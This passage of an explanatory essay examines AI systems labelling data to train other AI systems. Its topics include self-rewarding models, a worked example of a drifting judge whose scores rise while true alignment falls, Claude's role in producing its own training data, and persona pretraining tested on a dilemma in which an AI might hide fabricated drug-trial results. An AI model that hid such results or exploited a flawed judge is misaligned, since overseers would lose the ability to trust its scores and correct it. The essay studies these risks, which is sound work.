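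The gain may come from fresher judgments or from skipping the reward model, which copies the judge imperfectly. The experiment does not separate the two. Either way, the direct method keeps the judgments relevant but does not make the judge better at close calls.

### Repeating the cycle

Lee and colleagues also used the direct method in a strict case of self-improvement, where the judge and the starting student were the same model. On helpful dialogue, raters preferred the trained student to the starting model 66% of the time. An obvious next step is to make the improved student the new judge and repeat the training.

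Yuan, Pang and colleagues had popularised this idea earlier in 2024 with *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them, and DPO then trained it to prefer the best response to the worst. The trained model labelled the next round. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from about 10% to 15% and then 20%. Its responses also more than doubled in length, and AI judges at the time tended to favour long answers, so the gain in quality is uncertain.

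*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's best and worst responses improve together, so preference pairs built from them have less and less contrast. The paper restores the contrast by taking the rejected responses from the original model, but the model being trained is then compared with mistakes it no longer makes.

Young considers what repeated rounds of training would do in theory, without experiments. If a constitution activates the same internal direction in every round, the student moves towards that direction and then stops improving. If training changes the direction the constitution activates, the student follows each change and may become harmful.

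Young's two-dimensional example can show both cases. The student starts almost indifferent to safety, and each round adds the judge's direction to the student's own. The judge's direction stays 18° away from true safety in the steady case, and turns another 15° away after each round in the drifting case. The 15° figure is invented, since Young gives no estimate. The last column measures alignment with the drifting judge's current direction instead of with true safety.

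| Rounds completed | Steady judge: true alignment | Drifting judge: true alignment | Drifting judge: apparent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

With a steady judge, the first round brings most of the improvement, and later rounds approach a limit of 0.95. With a drifting judge, true alignment peaks after two rounds. After five rounds the student is worse than it was after one, but the judge rates it higher. A developer who relied on that judge would see a near-perfect score in the third round, just after true alignment began to fall.

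The student's direction also gets longer in both cases, from 1 to about 5.5. In this model, a longer direction makes the probabilities more extreme, so the student's confidence rises even when its preferences have stopped improving. A developer could detect the drift by keeping the first judge and having it score every later student, but only while that judge can still interpret the student's writing correctly.

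### Claude's part in training Claude

At least one frontier developer has its models help to train their successors. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the 2026 constitution to make several kinds of training data:

- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses that fit its values
- rankings of possible responses

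Claude models have had some part in the principles, the responses and the labels that Anthropic can use to train future versions of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that several Claude models contributed to its text.

People at Anthropic and outside experts also contributed, and the company tests the resulting models in other ways, so the loop is not closed. The other tests it lists are evaluations, investigations of alignment failures, and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Anthropic also concedes that its current training, even if it succeeds, "might fail later as models become more capable".

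Under the constitution, Claude should put human oversight ahead of its other values for now, as a safeguard in case training has left those values flawed. But Claude has to learn this priority too, presumably from the same kinds of data. A consistent error in the rankings could therefore weaken the safeguard along with the values it is supposed to back up.

Outsiders cannot judge how likely that is, because Anthropic's announcement gives neither an error rate for Claude's rankings nor the number that people check. It also doesn't specify whether an older Claude ranks a newer one's responses or each model ranks its own. The evening after the constitution came out, about 15 people who work on AI safety met to discuss it. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* collects their recommendations, which include more openness about how Anthropic trains Claude's character.

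### Putting value data into pretraining

Preference pairs arrive late, when the student has already learned most of what it knows. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether AI-written value data works better if the model sees it from the start. They did not use preference pairs. Their method has three steps:

1. A classifier finds the harmful documents in a pretraining set of about 500 million. The researchers add an equal amount of harmless text, which brings the selection to 51.4 million documents.
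2. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters reads part of each selected document and writes a short first-person comment on it in the light of a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.5% of the training text.
3. The student trains on the documents and the comments together, learning to predict both. Afterwards it trains on 300,000 conversations that the same Qwen model wrote under the same constitution.

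For comparison, other students' pretraining included the comments only in its last stage, or not at all. All the students then had the same training on conversations.

The main test used moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options. The largest student models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained on the comments from the start gave the risky option the higher probability 19 percentage points less often than those trained on them only at the end. Training on the comments only at the end was enough to make the models resist jailbreaks.

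The advantage also grew with scale. It was only about 4 points in students with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. On difficult questions about the constitution, the advantage doubled with scale, from 7 points to 14. If the trend continued, value data would become more effective as models grow. But the trend is based on only two model sizes, and the training data also changed between them. Minder and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results hold at frontier scale.

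The early comments also lost most of their advantage on the dilemmas when the researchers replaced the matching conversations with ordinary ones. A developer would therefore still need post-training data that expresses the same values, and a person or model to label or write it.

The method may help with a weakness of self-labelling that Young identifies. A model cannot draw on values that were rare or absent in its pretraining text, such as the norms of a small culture or moral views that changed after the text was collected. Comments written under a constitution could add such values to the text. However, the model writing the comments learned from much the same web text, so it may not understand those values either.

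Using the data earlier in training still requires a good labeller. The Qwen model had more than ten times as many parameters as the largest student, but a company training its most capable model has no much larger model to label its data. Minder and colleagues used human review to choose the Qwen model and refine its instructions, but people can't read all 51 million comments. The comments had a lasting effect on the students' values, so a consistent error in them would probably last too.

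### Better judges or hidden errors?

One view is that AI labels will improve without intervention as models grow. Larger models recognise harm more accurately, and the newest judges are much less affected by the order of two responses than those of 2024. Young's ceiling on self-labelling rises as models come to represent values more completely. In Lee's harmlessness test, a model trained on AI labels did better with human judges than one trained on human labels. If each generation of models can supply the better labels it needs, the labels could stay adequate indefinitely.

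Bai and colleagues were more careful, expecting AI supervision to keep working if the supervisor's capabilities grow in proportion to the student's and the supervisor itself keeps to the intended goals. The evidence that judges improve mostly concerns their capabilities. Greater capability does not ensure that a supervisor keeps to the intended goals, and some biases, such as self-preference and the values inherited from a base model, can grow with model size.

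The opposing view is that as judges improve, people lose the means to find the errors that remain. The first sign of this is in the human labels. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators of the summary data agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, which is no more than their best AI labeller agreed with them. (The comparison is a little generous to the AI, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotators were confident.)

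Suppose that people mislabel 15% of pairs at random, which gives about this level of agreement between them. A judge that is right with probability $a$ will then match their labels with probability

$$0.85\,a + 0.15\,(1-a)$$

A perfect judge agrees with the annotators 85% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them 78% of the time. A judge that had learned to copy the annotators' mistakes could reach 90% agreement. A developer who chose judges by their agreement with people would then pick this last judge, even though it is the worst of the three for training a student model.

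Careful experts make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, so better human checks can delay the problem. These checks can be small. If a judge mislabels one pair in a hundred, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one of its mistakes. But the expert still has to recognise the mistake. Anyone would recognise it in the wifi pair, but even a specialist might not notice that one of two clinical trial plans subtly favours the company that paid for the trial.

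Both views can be right about the same judge, because its overall accuracy can rise while a growing share of its remaining errors falls in cases that people cannot assess. The published experiments are better at detecting the rise in accuracy than the shift in errors, because they score each label against a trusted answer, which researchers can only supply for cases that people can still assess.
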